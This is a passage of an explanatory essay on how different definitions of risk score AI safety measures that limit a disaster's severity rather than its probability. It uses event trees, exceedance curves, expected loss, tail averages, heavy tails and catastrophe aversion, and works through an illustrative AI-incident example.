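# Scoring AI safety measures that make a disaster smaller but no rarer

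## How is risk defined, and where does severity enter?

AI safety measures are steps that developers, governments and others take to reduce the harm artificial intelligence might cause through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. A preventive measure lowers the chance of a disaster, as a ban on smoking in hotel bedrooms does for fires. A damage-limiting measure leaves that chance unchanged but reduces the harm if a disaster happens, as a fire door does. How much credit an analyst gives a damage-limiting measure depends on how they define risk. If they define it as the probability of disaster, which is common, the measure gets no credit because it doesn't change that probability.

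Suppose an AI-related incident has a 20% chance of starting in a given year. It might be the release of a pathogen designed with AI help, or an attack by AI agents on hospital networks. Most such incidents end without killing anyone, but one in ten escalates and kills 1,000,000 people. The chance of a million deaths that year is therefore 10% of 20%, or 2%. Two measures are available. Measure P (for probability) halves that chance to 1% and leaves the death toll at 1,000,000. Measure S (for severity) leaves the chance at 2% and halves the death toll to 500,000.

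A scenario is one complete course that the year could take. Its likelihood is the chance that the year goes that way, and its severity is the harm it does, measured here in deaths. An event tree is the usual diagram for working out scenarios and their likelihoods. *Event tree*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a tree that starts from an event that challenges a plant and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails, until every branch ends in safe recovery or a damaged reactor core. The example needs only two forks, one for whether an incident starts and one for whether it then escalates. Multiplying the chances along each branch gives an 80% chance of no incident, an 18% chance of an incident that does not escalate, and a 2% chance of a disaster.

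An estimate usually reports the probability of one event on such a tree, called the counted event. For now, the counted event is the start of an incident. Preventive measures then include training a chatbot to refuse help with biological weapons and protecting a powerful model's files from theft. Damage-limiting measures include an emergency shutdown that halts AI agents during an attack and a stockpile of masks and vaccines.

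### Risk as a set of triplets

When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define the word "risk". The committee worked for four years and gave up, as Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), and advised authors to choose their own definitions and explain them clearly. Stan Kaplan had by then offered a definition himself. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Every scenario gets a row with three entries, a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole list:

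R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The American nuclear regulator defines risk by the same three questions, which it calls the "risk triplet" in NRC's *Probabilistic risk analysis*.

In the example, the list has three rows: no incident (80%, no deaths), an incident that dies out (18%, no deaths) and an escalated incident (2%, 1,000,000 deaths). Measure P lowers the probability in the last row to 1%, and the other probabilities adjust to keep the total at 100%. Measure S lowers the deaths in the last row to 500,000. Each measure changes the list and therefore the risk.

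Kaplan and Garrick sorted the scenarios from least to most damaging and added up the probabilities from the worst end. They plotted these running totals against damage, which gave a staircase, and smoothed it into a "risk curve". This is an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that the loss will be at least a given size. Engineers call it an FN curve when the losses are deaths, and TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* dates its first use to the nuclear industry of the 1960s.

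In the example, the chance of at least one death is 2%, and so is the chance of at least 1,000 deaths or at least 900,000. The risk curve is therefore a flat line at 2% that runs out to 1,000,000 deaths and then drops to zero. Measure P lowers the line to 1% without moving the drop, while Measure S keeps the line at 2% and moves the drop to 500,000 deaths. Kaplan and Garrick read two values off the ends of a risk curve drawn on logarithmic axes, the probability of any damage at all and the maximum possible damage. P halves the probability of any deaths, and S halves the maximum number of deaths.

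The area under an exceedance curve is the expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. In the example, the area is a rectangle 2% high and 1,000,000 wide, so the expected loss is 20,000 deaths a year. P removes the top half of the rectangle and S removes the right half, so either one alone reduces the expected loss to 10,000 deaths a year.

Kaplan and Garrick called the phrase "risk is probability times consequence" misleading and proposed "probability *and* consequence" instead. Multiplication can give a rare, terrible scenario the same score as a common, mild one, and they thought these plainly different. With many scenarios, the product becomes the mean of the curve, but they held that the risk is the curve itself because a single number can't capture the idea. The TU Delft chapter adds a practical objection that the mean alone doesn't show whether a risk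 comes from many small accidents or a few enormous ones.

The curves don't show whether P or S is better, though, because they cross. The chance of at least 100,000 deaths is lower under P (1%, compared with 2% under S), but the chance of at least 800,000 deaths is lower under S (zero, compared with 1% under P). Kaplan and Garrick drew crossing curves for two unnamed designs and conceded that one cannot readily say which risk is bigger. Each measure is still better than doing nothing, because neither curve ever rises above the original. We can therefore give S some credit before choosing a formula.

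Kaplan and Garrick allowed that an analyst choosing between P and S could attach a utility function, a scale of how bad each size of loss is, and average over it to get one number, but they warned that this throws away a great deal of information. They preferred to show the decision-maker both sets of curves, state the difference in cost, and ask whether the better option is worth it. That works for a choice between two designs, but it is less helpful to a government with forty proposals to rank.

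Kaplan and Garrick thought that a single curve, like a single number, was not enough to describe risk. They used "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of belief based on evidence. Nobody can rerun a year many times to see how often AI incidents escalate, so an analyst has to be unsure about the frequency itself. Kaplan and Garrick therefore used a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. On the 90% curve, for instance, the analyst is 90% confident that losses of a given size or more happen no more often than the curve shows. The family of curves also shows uncertainty about severity. If experts disagree about whether S would save half the victims or a tenth of them, the single cliff at 500,000 becomes a range of possible cliffs.

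Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, had also objected that any list of scenarios is finite and the danger may lie in one that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick added a row for "other" scenarios and proposed to estimate its probability like any other, starting from the evidence that nothing in that row has happened yet. An analysis without this row may well undervalue measures that limit damage. Many preventive measures block a particular route to disaster that somebody has already identified, while spare hospital capacity or a food reserve can help whatever the route. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) includes unforeseen events in one of its definitions of resilience, as the ability of a system to keep or restore its basic functions after an event, "even unknown".

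Severity also needs a unit, and the choice of unit can affect how much S is worth. A vaccine stockpile might halve the deaths from an epidemic but reduce the economic losses much less, so it would score higher if severity were measured in deaths than in money. Kaplan and Garrick let the damage entry hold several quantities at once, such as lives and property, which turns the curve into a surface.

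### What rival definitions give to measure S

The simplest definition of risk is the probability of an undesirable event. Under this definition, P halves the risk and S leaves it unchanged. Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, counts the definition among the "myths" of the field. He points out in *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* that the same machine failure can be trivial or disastrous, depending on the barriers around it and the number of people exposed. People still use the definition when they give a figure like "a 2% chance of disaster".

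The opposite definition appears in the TU Delft chapter, in a list of eleven formal definitions from the social sciences. It equates risk with the seriousness of the worst possible consequence, so S halves the risk and P leaves it unchanged. Another definition on the list is variance, a measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average. Because variance depends on the square of the loss, P cuts it by about half and S by about three quarters. This favors S, but variance can also be low when harm is nearly certain. Aven compares an even chance of one death with a near certainty of one death, and the near certainty has a much smaller variance even though nobody would call it safer.

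Probability times consequence is the old standard. Abraham de Moivre defined risk as an expected value in a Royal Society paper of 1711, according to *Definitions and Terminology*. Modern versions often split the product into steps. Aven quotes a formula for terrorism risk, from Willis (2007), that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that an attack does damage, and the expected damage if it does. The running example has the same form:

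20% × 10% × 1,000,000 deaths = 20,000 deaths

Halving any one of the three factors gives 10,000, so reducing S lowers the product exactly as much as reducing P by the same proportion.

Whether that is fair depends partly on whether the average describes anything that will happen. It does in Aven's example of Norwegian road traffic, where about 250 people died in the year he considered and 250 was a good prediction for the next. In the running example, the average is 20,000 deaths a year, but no year has 20,000 deaths. On average, 98 years in a hundred have none and two have a million. Aven warns that an expected loss of 0.01 deaths can conceal a small chance of millions. Willis accepted the average anyway, apparently because a single number has the advantage of making terrorism risks easy to compare and add up. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls the expected value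 a simple but insufficient definition, because it cannot serve a decision-maker who gives extra weight to extreme losses. She describes risk with the exceedance curve, which shows the chances that losses exceed different levels. Tail averages also account for extreme losses, by reporting the mean loss in a stated worst share of cases.

Standards bodies define risk more vaguely. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, tells writers of safety standards that risk is a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm. This definition doesn't require multiplying the two. A company could instead report them as a pair of numbers or place them on a coloured grid, and S could earn credit under any of these methods by lowering the severity.

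A note to the ISO/IEC definition includes the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm in *probability*, together with people's exposure to the hazard and the occurrence of a hazardous event. This makes sense for a fixed injury such as a crushed hand, because a worker's chance to pull the hand away affects the probability of that injury. For S, however, it means that two careful assessors could record the same effect in different columns. One writes 2% and 500,000 deaths, while the other keeps the harm at 1,000,000 deaths and lowers the probability to 1%. If a colleague then combines both reductions, writing 1% and 500,000 deaths, the expected loss is 5,000 deaths instead of 10,000 because the colleague has counted the effect of S twice.

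Guide 51 also ranks ways of reducing risk. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Emergency stops count as an additional protective measure. ISO/IEC justify this order by reliability rather than by a preference for prevention. Protection built into a product's basic design tends to keep working, whereas guards fail and people ignore instructions. A design that makes any accident small would therefore qualify for the top rank, as would one that makes accidents rare.

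Aven defines risk without probability. A driver faces risk whether or not anyone has worked out the odds, so Aven treats probability as a tool for describing risk. In *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, he reviews eleven definitions and settles on a combination of events, their consequences, and uncertainty about both, abbreviated (A,C,U). He also accepts a plainer version, "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity. The Society for Risk Analysis tried again to define risk under his leadership, and its 2018 glossary includes that version among seven acceptable definitions. The glossary lists the triplets and the expected loss separately, as ways to measure risk, with the caveat that none of the measures is risk itself.

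Aven's definition explicitly includes severity, so S reduces the risk. The definition doesn't specify by how much, or whether S reduces it more than P does. Aven also questions the inputs, because every probability rests on background knowledge, and some of that knowledge is really assumption. He describes an oil platform where analysts put the chance of a leak at 10%. The managers were worried that critical equipment was deteriorating, but the analysts had assumed that a special maintenance programme would cope with the problem. The estimate of 500,000 deaths under measure S would rest on similar hidden assumptions, for instance that hospitals keep running or that someone presses the shutdown button in time.

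Aven reports a simple test for exposing such assumptions. An uncertain factor rates as "high" if the result is sensitive to it and at least one of four conditions holds: the analysis relies on strong simplifications, data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or the phenomenon is poorly understood. Both the death toll of an escalated AI incident and the 2% would probably meet all four conditions.

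Kaplan and Garrick believed that their family of curves already accounted for uncertainty, and that two rational people with the same evidence must draw the same curves. Aven doubts that the curves can capture all the uncertainty. Practitioners have mostly ignored the dispute. Aven complains in *On the gap between theory and practice in defining and understanding risk* (2023) that applied work still uses all sorts of definitions, many of them decades old. A reader of an AI risk estimate therefore has to find out which definition its producers used.

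### How the label depends on the counted event

S reduces what the Society's glossary calls vulnerability, which is the risk given that a particular event has occurred. One way to measure vulnerability is the expected number of deaths given that event. If the event is an escalated incident, S halves vulnerability from 1,000,000 deaths to 500,000, and P has no effect on it. An analyst who reported both probability and vulnerability would show the effects of both S and P.

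But the definition leaves the choice of event to the analyst. If the event is instead the start of an incident, the expected toll given that event is 10% of 1,000,000, or 100,000 deaths. If measure P is an emergency shutdown that cuts the chance of escalation from 10% to 5%, incidents start as often as before, but each kills 50,000 people on average. Even if they agree on every fact about the shutdown, an analyst who counts incidents will call it damage-limiting, while one who counts mass deaths will call it preventive, because the probability of mass deaths falls from 2% to 1%.

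The table follows three measures through the example: one that halves the chance of an incident starting, the shutdown, and measure S.

| What the analyst reports | No measure | Half the chance of starting | Half the chance of escalating | Half the deaths (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an incident starts | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of at least 100,000 deaths | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
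| Chance of at least 1,000,000 deaths | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Expected deaths | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Of the three measures, only the one that makes incidents rarer is preventive whatever the analyst counts. Refusal training for chatbots is a measure of this kind, if it works. The shutdown's label changes between the first row and the second. The label for S changes later. If the analyst counts only disasters that kill at least a million people, S scores as perfect prevention because it eliminates them, although half a million people still die with the same 2% probability as before. A high threshold can therefore overstate the value of a damage-limiting measure as badly as a low one can understate it.

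Safety engineers know this problem from the bowtie diagram, which places a "top event" in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Guidance from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, classes barriers before the top event as preventive and barriers after it as recovery barriers. The top event is meant to be the moment when control is lost, but *The bowtie method*, a guide from the software vendor Wolters Kluwer, says that choosing this moment is largely subjective and pragmatic, and that teams often reword the top event after finishing the rest of the diagram. Rewording it can change a barrier from preventive to recovery, or the reverse, even if the equipment stays the same.

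Nuclear engineers faced this problem when "core damage", the old dividing line between prevention and mitigation (limiting damage), might not mean the same thing for new reactor designs. SciPod's *Balancing Safety*, a popular summary of work by the safety consultant Karl Fleming and colleagues, describes their solution. They treat prevention and mitigation as roles that a system plays at different points in a sequence of events, and most safety systems play both. A reliable system helps prevent worse outcomes later in the sequence, and the same system, if it is capable enough, reduces the consequences when it is needed.

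The running example makes the labels look tidier than they would be in practice, because all its disasters are the same size. Suppose instead that the chance of at least 100,000 deaths is 2%, of at least 200,000 is 1%, of at least 400,000 is 0.5%, and so on, halving with each doubling. A damage-limiting measure now halves every death toll. With the measure in place, an incident kills at least 200,000 people only if it would otherwise have killed at least 400,000, and the chance of that is 0.5%. The measure therefore cuts the probability of at least 200,000 deaths from 1% to 0.5%, just as a preventive measure would if it halved the chance of every disaster. Halving the tolls lowers the probability of reaching such a threshold by more than half if large disasters are rarer than this pattern implies, and by less than half if they are more common. An analyst who reports only the chance of passing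 a threshold may thus give a damage-limiting measure no credit, partial credit or too much, depending on where the threshold is and how steeply the probability falls as death tolls rise near it.

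## What does expected loss hide?

Measure P leaves a 1% annual chance of 1,000,000 deaths and Measure S a 2% annual chance of 500,000, so both have an expected loss of 10,000 deaths a year. An analyst who compares proposals by expected loss alone would rate them equally and miss the difference in how often disasters happen and how many people each one kills. Over a thousand years of unchanged conditions, we should expect about ten disasters under P and about twenty under S, each half as deadly.

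### Haimes's objection and his method

Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer who worked mainly on water supplies, complained in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value* (1992) that risk analysts lump catastrophes together with events of no consequence. In his standard example, an industrial solvent has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 2 parts per billion in a town's wells and a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching 20,000 parts per billion. As Haimes calculated in *Water System Complexity and the Misuse of Modeling and Optimization*, each possibility adds 0.2 parts per billion to the expected concentration, but no water manager would treat them as the same problem. His 1984 chapter in *Risk Assessment for the Prevention of Groundwater Contamination* makes the same point with deaths. An accident that kills 10,000 people with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 contributes as much to the mean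 as one that kills one person with a frequency of 1 in 10.

Haimes had several reasons for thinking this wrong, some better than others. He observed that managers care about the case in front of them rather than the average over similar cases, and that one disaster can end a career despite many earlier good decisions. He called this attitude "not on my watch". That explains how managers behave, but it doesn't show that the public should want them to behave that way, since a manager who fears blame may overspend on the one accident that would make the news. His complaint that averaging loses information is more useful here. When planners combine cost, soil erosion and flooding into one score using fixed weights, nobody can see afterwards how much of one they traded for another. Haimes thought that averaging over probabilities hides the trade-off between common and rare losses in the same way.

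His remedy was the partitioned multiobjective risk method, which he developed with Eric Asbeck in the early 1980s. It keeps the averages but takes several of them:

1. For each option, list the scenarios with their frequencies and damages, as Kaplan and Garrick did, and draw the exceedance curve.
2. Cut the probability axis into bands, using the same cuts for every option. Cuts at 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, for instance, separate common losses from uncommon ones and uncommon ones from extreme ones.
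3. Read off the damage at which each option's curve crosses each cut. These damages usually differ between options.
4. Work out the mean damage within each band.
5. Show decision-makers how each mean changes as they spend more, and let them choose.

The mean for the extreme band gets the label f₄. Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, gave the formula as

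f₄ = E[X | X > β] = ∫ x p(x) dx ÷ ∫ p(x) dx, with both integrals running from β to infinity

Here X is the loss, p(x) is its probability density and β is the loss at the last cut. The top integral adds up loss times probability across the extreme band, and the bottom one gives the probability that the loss falls in that band. Haimes wanted decision-makers to see f₄ alongside the ordinary mean, f₅.

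Karlsson and Haimes (1989), in *Risk Assessment of Extreme Events*, used the method to weigh the cost of strengthening a dam against the mean damage from floods at least as rare as a chosen cut-off. Engineers at Cornell University later tested the method for the US Army Corps of Engineers and came to oppose it. Stedinger, Heath and Thompson (1996), in *Risk Analysis for Dam Safety Evaluation*, imagined a dam with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year. Raising it and widening its spillway makes failure ten times rarer, but a taller dam holds back more water, so a failure does more damage.

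| | Existing dam | Modified dam |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Damage if the dam fails | $70 million | $100 million |
| Expected damage per year | $480,800 | $484,100 |
| Mean damage in the worst 1 in 10,000 years | $70 million | $23 million |
| Mean damage in the worst 1 in 100,000 years | $70 million | $100 million |

The expected damage hardly changes, which is the kind of result Haimes complained about. His extreme-event mean does change, but whether it rises or falls depends on the cut. At 1 in 10,000, the existing dam's band consists entirely of failures, while nine tenths of the modified dam's band consists of floods that the dam survives, so the modification looks excellent. At 1 in 100,000, both bands consist entirely of failures. The mean then rises because each failure does more damage, and the tenfold drop in the chance of failure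 has no effect on it.

Stedinger and colleagues thought this was reason enough to doubt the method, especially since a study that Haimes co-wrote had called the choice of cuts "a somewhat arbitrary process". In *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events*, Mitsiopoulos and Haimes (1989) acknowledged that f₄ is sensitive to the boundary of the extreme band. They also acknowledged that analysts with few observations have to assume a shape for the tail, and that f₄ depends on the shape they assume. Mitsiopoulos and Haimes looked for limits on f₄ that would hold for any tail shape.

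### Tail averages and thresholds for P and S

Banks and insurers use the same idea under other names. Value at risk is the worst loss over some period at a stated level of confidence. Haimes pointed out that it is essentially the cut point β, and that f₄ is what finance calls conditional value at risk, the tail average. For a loss X and a worst share q, such as 1%, the definitions are:

VaR(q) = the smallest x for which P(X > x) ≤ q

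TA(q) = (1/q) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to q

The integral adds up the losses in the worst share of cases, and dividing by q turns the total into a mean.

Many texts define the tail average as a conditional mean instead of an integral. *A risk-aversion approach for the Multiobjective Stochastic Programming problem* (2020), for example, takes the mean over all outcomes x for which the chance of a loss no greater than x is at least β, where β is now a confidence level such as 95%. This works for smooth distributions but goes wrong when a single outcome has a sizeable probability. In the running example, 98% of years have no deaths, so a loss of zero meets the 95% condition. The formula therefore averages over every year and gives 20,000 deaths, although the mean of the worst 5% is 400,000. The integral avoids this error by including only enough of the zero-death years to make up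 the 5%.

We can check the figure of 400,000 by counting. With no measure, the worst five years in a typical hundred are two with 1,000,000 deaths and three with none, so the mean is 400,000. Under P, the worst five are one year with 1,000,000 deaths and four with none. Under S, they are two years with 500,000 deaths and three with none. Both give a mean of 200,000, so the measures tie at this cut-off, as they do on expected loss.

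The worst year in the hundred has 1,000,000 deaths both with no measure and under P, because P leaves exactly one such year. Under S it has 500,000. The mean of the worst 1% is therefore the same under P as with no measure, even though P prevents half of the disasters.

A short formula covers every cut-off when disasters come in a single size. If a disaster has probability p and kills x people, then

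TA(q) = x × min(1, p/q)

When q is larger than p, the tail average equals the expected loss divided by q, so it ranks measures as the expected loss would. When q is smaller than p, it equals x, whatever the probability. P and S tie at cut-offs of 2% or more, and P gets no credit at 1% or less. In between, P gets partial credit. For example, the mean of the worst 1.5% is about 667,000 under P and 500,000 under S. P doesn't beat S at any cut-off. A regulator who chose "the worst 1%" because it sounded prudent would have rated P worthless, perhaps without noticing.

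| Score | No measure | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, worst 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value at risk, worst 1% | 1,000,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Value at risk, worst 0.5% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 400,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of at least 100,000 deaths | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of at least 1,000,000 deaths | 2% | 1% | 0% |

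Value at risk is even more erratic than the tail average. At 5% it misses the disaster, because a 2% event lies beyond the cutoff. At 1% P gets a perfect score, but only because it cuts the chance of disaster to exactly 1%. If P had cut it to 1.01%, the value at risk would still have been 1,000,000.

Value at risk is the loss at a chosen probability. A threshold probability uses the same curve to give the probability of exceeding a chosen loss. P gets the same credit at both thresholds in the table, while S goes from no credit to full credit as the threshold rises above 500,000 deaths.

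Stedinger and colleagues nevertheless preferred fixed losses to fixed probabilities, because people can picture a flood that does $50 million of damage more easily than the worst 1 in 10,000 years. A fixed loss also means the same thing before and after a measure takes effect, whereas the events that fill a probability band change. Karlsson and Haimes tried averaging the tail above a fixed loss, but Stedinger and colleagues report that the resulting means mostly sat close to the lower limit of the extreme range and barely differed between options. This method would not improve P's score in the running example either, because the mean toll of disasters that kill at least 100,000 people is 1,000,000 with or without P, and would still be 1,000,000 if P made them a thousand times rarer.

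### What the average already includes

Defenders of expected loss can reply that it hides less than Haimes suggested. If an analyst computes it from the whole exceedance curve, the extreme losses are already in it. Haimes's own quantities show this. If w₂, w₃ and w₄ are the probabilities of the common, uncommon and extreme bands, and f₂, f₃ and f₄ are the mean losses within them, then

f₅ = w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

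The ordinary mean includes f₄ multiplied by the chance of an extreme loss. Haimes's two accidents have the same expected loss because over 100,000 years we should expect one accident that kills 10,000 people and 10,000 accidents that kill one person each. Anyone who thinks the single large accident is worse has to explain why it matters that the deaths happen together. There may be a good explanation, but it would be about values, because the arithmetic is correct.

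The same multiplication shows why the modified dam has higher expected damage. The worst 1 in 10,000 years contribute $7,000 a year to the existing dam's expected damage and $2,300 to the modified dam's, a saving of $4,700. But the wider spillway lets more water through in lesser floods, those with a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, which adds about $8,000 a year. The modification therefore raises expected damage by about $3,300 a year. A decision-maker who saw only that average damage in the worst years fell from $70 million to $23 million would miss this increase.

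Stedinger and colleagues recommended showing this breakdown for every size of loss, with a function they called partial expected damage:

C*(x) = ∫ s dF(s), with s running from x upwards

Here F is the probability that the loss is no greater than a given size, so C*(x) is the part of the expected loss that comes from losses larger than x. At x = 0 it is the whole expected loss. They computed C*(x) for a second dam, modelled on one in the northeastern United States. Raising the crest by ten feet would make failure about 14 times rarer, yet expected deaths would stay at 1.47 a year. C*(x) shows that most of those deaths come from modest floods that kill one or two people, and a higher crest would not prevent those deaths. A failure would kill about 20 people if the flood warning also failed, and failures account for less than 0.0005 of the 1.47 deaths.

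It seems fairer to treat the average as a correct measure of a small saving in lives than as hiding a large improvement in safety. Stedinger and colleagues accepted that the authorities might still demand a lower chance of failure for its own sake, and noted that a higher crest would meet that demand without harming the people living just below the dam. In the running example, by contrast, all 20,000 expected deaths come from the tail, the disasters that kill at least 100,000, so C*(100,000) is also 20,000.

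Expected loss is also practical because analysts can calculate it one branch of an event tree at a time. In the example, an incident that has started kills 100,000 people on average, and multiplying by the 20% chance of a start gives 20,000. Tail averages don't combine in this way. Once an incident has started, the chance of a million deaths is 10%, so the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes is 1,000,000. Multiplying that by 20% gives 200,000, half the correct figure of 400,000. *Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 2. Rare Events* (Frohwein, Haimes and Lambert, 2000) addresses this problem with an approximation that separates into parts an analyst can optimise. A government comparing forty proposals, each acting on a different branch, may still prefer expected loss because it needs no approximation.

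### When the largest losses decide the average

The defence of expected loss depends on somebody knowing the whole curve. An error in the far tail hardly matters for the northeastern dam. When Stedinger and colleagues swapped in a rainfall distribution with much more extreme storms, failure became about nine times more likely, but expected deaths went from 1.47 to 1.43 a year. They fell slightly because the new distribution made some moderate storms rarer. A failure of that dam kills only about 20 people however hard it rains, but losses from other hazards can keep growing much further into the tail.

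A distribution has a heavy tail, also called a fat tail, if the probability of large losses falls more slowly than exponentially as the losses grow. The usual example is a power law, in which the chance of a loss of at least x is proportional to 1/xᵃ. The larger the exponent *a*, the faster the probability falls. The mean loss is finite if *a* is greater than 1, but infinite if *a* is 1 or less and losses have no upper limit.

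Even a finite mean can be hard to estimate. With *a* at 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from disasters at least a thousand times larger than the smallest on the curve, and only one disaster in 2,000 is that large. An analyst who simulated a few hundred disasters would probably see none that large and would greatly underestimate the mean.

An exponent of exactly 1 gives the halving pattern described earlier, which starts from a 2% chance of at least 100,000 deaths. Disasters that kill between 100,000 and 200,000 people then add about 1,400 expected deaths a year. So do those that kill between 200,000 and 400,000, and so does every doubling after that, with the total never settling down. Deaths do have a ceiling, since there are only about eight billion people alive. If the toll cannot exceed a cap C, the expected toll is

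2,000 × (1 + ln(C / 100,000)) deaths a year

This gives about 6,600 when C is one million and about 24,600 when C is eight billion. The cap makes the answer finite, but the answer depends heavily on the cap chosen.

The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), using consumption rather than deaths. He asked how highly people today should value one more guaranteed unit of consumption in a future that warming might ruin. He started with a bell curve, which has a thin tail, but an analyst can only estimate the curve's spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the evidence turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has a power-law tail. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount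 makes it exponential. Meanwhile, an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are, and in Weitzman's model this value rises exponentially with the size of the disaster. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline, so the expected value is infinite. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

He knew that a cap would remove the infinity, and he imposed one himself by setting a minimum level of consumption. He tied this floor to the amount a society would give up to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If he valued that destruction at 100 times yearly consumption per person, a typical figure for a single human life, the floor was about 1% of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it was 0.1%. He thought the figure for a whole civilisation should be much higher than 100 but couldn't say how much, and the expected value grows without limit as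 the figure rises. He didn't consider the cap much of a solution, because it replaced infinity with an enormous number that depended on a guess.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs rather special conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses a simpler model, in which a heavy tail makes the expected value infinite only if the value of an extra unit climbs steeply enough as people get poorer. The steepness required is the tail exponent plus one. Nordhaus estimated the exponent from falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for disasters in general and about 2.4 for the very worst. Even the lower exponent would require a steepness of 3.4, and Weitzman had used 2. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide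 in the air could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. A firm upper limit of this kind rules out an infinite expected value.

The evidence on output is weaker than it looks for a worldwide disaster, because those collapses happened in particular countries while others could still trade with them and send aid. The far end of the curve also comes from Liberia alone. The limit on warming removes the infinity, but Weitzman had already said that a limit would do that. The important question is whether the answer stops changing before the analysis reaches the limit.

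Nordhaus illustrated that question with building codes in an earthquake zone. Planners who consider only earthquakes likely to strike once in a century might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They can then repeat the analysis for rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance soon settles, they can ignore the remaining tail. If it grows to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000 and never settles, the tail determines the result and there is no best policy. Nordhaus thought nobody had yet shown climate change to be such a case, but he wanted analysts to watch for others. His candidates included financial meltdowns, asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

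He also separated the size of a risk from the value of doing something about it. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they don't affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss. A safety measure's score measures the value of acting, because it is the expected loss without the measure minus the expected loss with it.

If disasters follow the halving pattern, a vaccine stockpile that halves the toll of any disaster which would otherwise kill fewer than a million people, but is overwhelmed by anything larger, works in nine out of ten disasters. It averts about 2,300 expected deaths a year, whether the cap is one million or eight billion. A preventive measure that halves the chance of every disaster averts about 3,300 with the lower cap and about 12,300 with the higher one. The stockpile is therefore about two thirds as good as prevention with the lower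 cap and less than a fifth as good with the higher one, and the difference comes entirely from disasters too large for the stockpile to help.

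## At equal expected loss, is a smaller disaster better than a rarer one?

P and S tie on expected loss, so the choice is between a 1% chance of 1,000,000 deaths (P) and a 2% chance of 500,000 (S). Anyone who is risk-averse about deaths, meaning they prefer a known number of deaths to a gamble with the same average, should choose S.

To see why, suppose the disaster in S has struck and will kill 500,000 people, but you can choose to flip a fair coin instead. On heads nobody dies, and on tails 1,000,000 people die. The average toll is still 500,000, so a risk-averse person would refuse the flip. But a 2% chance of disaster followed by this flip is a 1% chance of 1,000,000 deaths, which is P. A risk-averse person would therefore choose S over P.

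Economists call P a mean-preserving spread of S, following Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970). In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) use the idea to define when one risk is more catastrophic than another with the same expected deaths. They call a preference for the less spread-out risk "catastrophe aversion".

The proof also works in symbols. Let D(x) be how bad the chooser thinks x deaths are, with D(0) = 0. Risk aversion means that each further death adds at least as much to D as the one before, so 500,000 deaths are at most half as bad as 1,000,000. Multiplying both sides by 2% gives

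2% × D(500,000) ≤ 1% × D(1,000,000)

The left side is the expected badness of S and the right side is that of P. The inequality holds whether risk aversion is mild or strong, so we can rank the two measures without knowing the exact shape of D.

### Why risk-averse people may still refuse to pay for prevention

In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called spending that makes a loss less likely "self-protection" and spending that makes it smaller "self-insurance". Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, give window bars as an example of self-protection, sprinklers and seat belts as examples of self-insurance, and good car brakes as an example of both. P is a kind of self-protection and S a kind of self-insurance.

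Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance, but not always on self-protection. An example in *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) shows how this can happen. Someone with wealth of 200 has a 65% chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 for self-protection that cuts the chance to 35%. The expected loss falls by 30, from 65 to 35, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent to paying. We can add a self-insurance option at the same price, which leaves the chance at 65% but shrinks the loss to about 54, so that the expected loss is again 35.

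| | Spend nothing | Cut the chance | Cut the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth if the loss happens | 100 | 70 | 116 |
| Chance of that | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| Wealth if it doesn't | 200 | 170 | 170 |
| Average wealth | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Worth to a risk-averse person | 127.5 | 124.6 | 132.7 |

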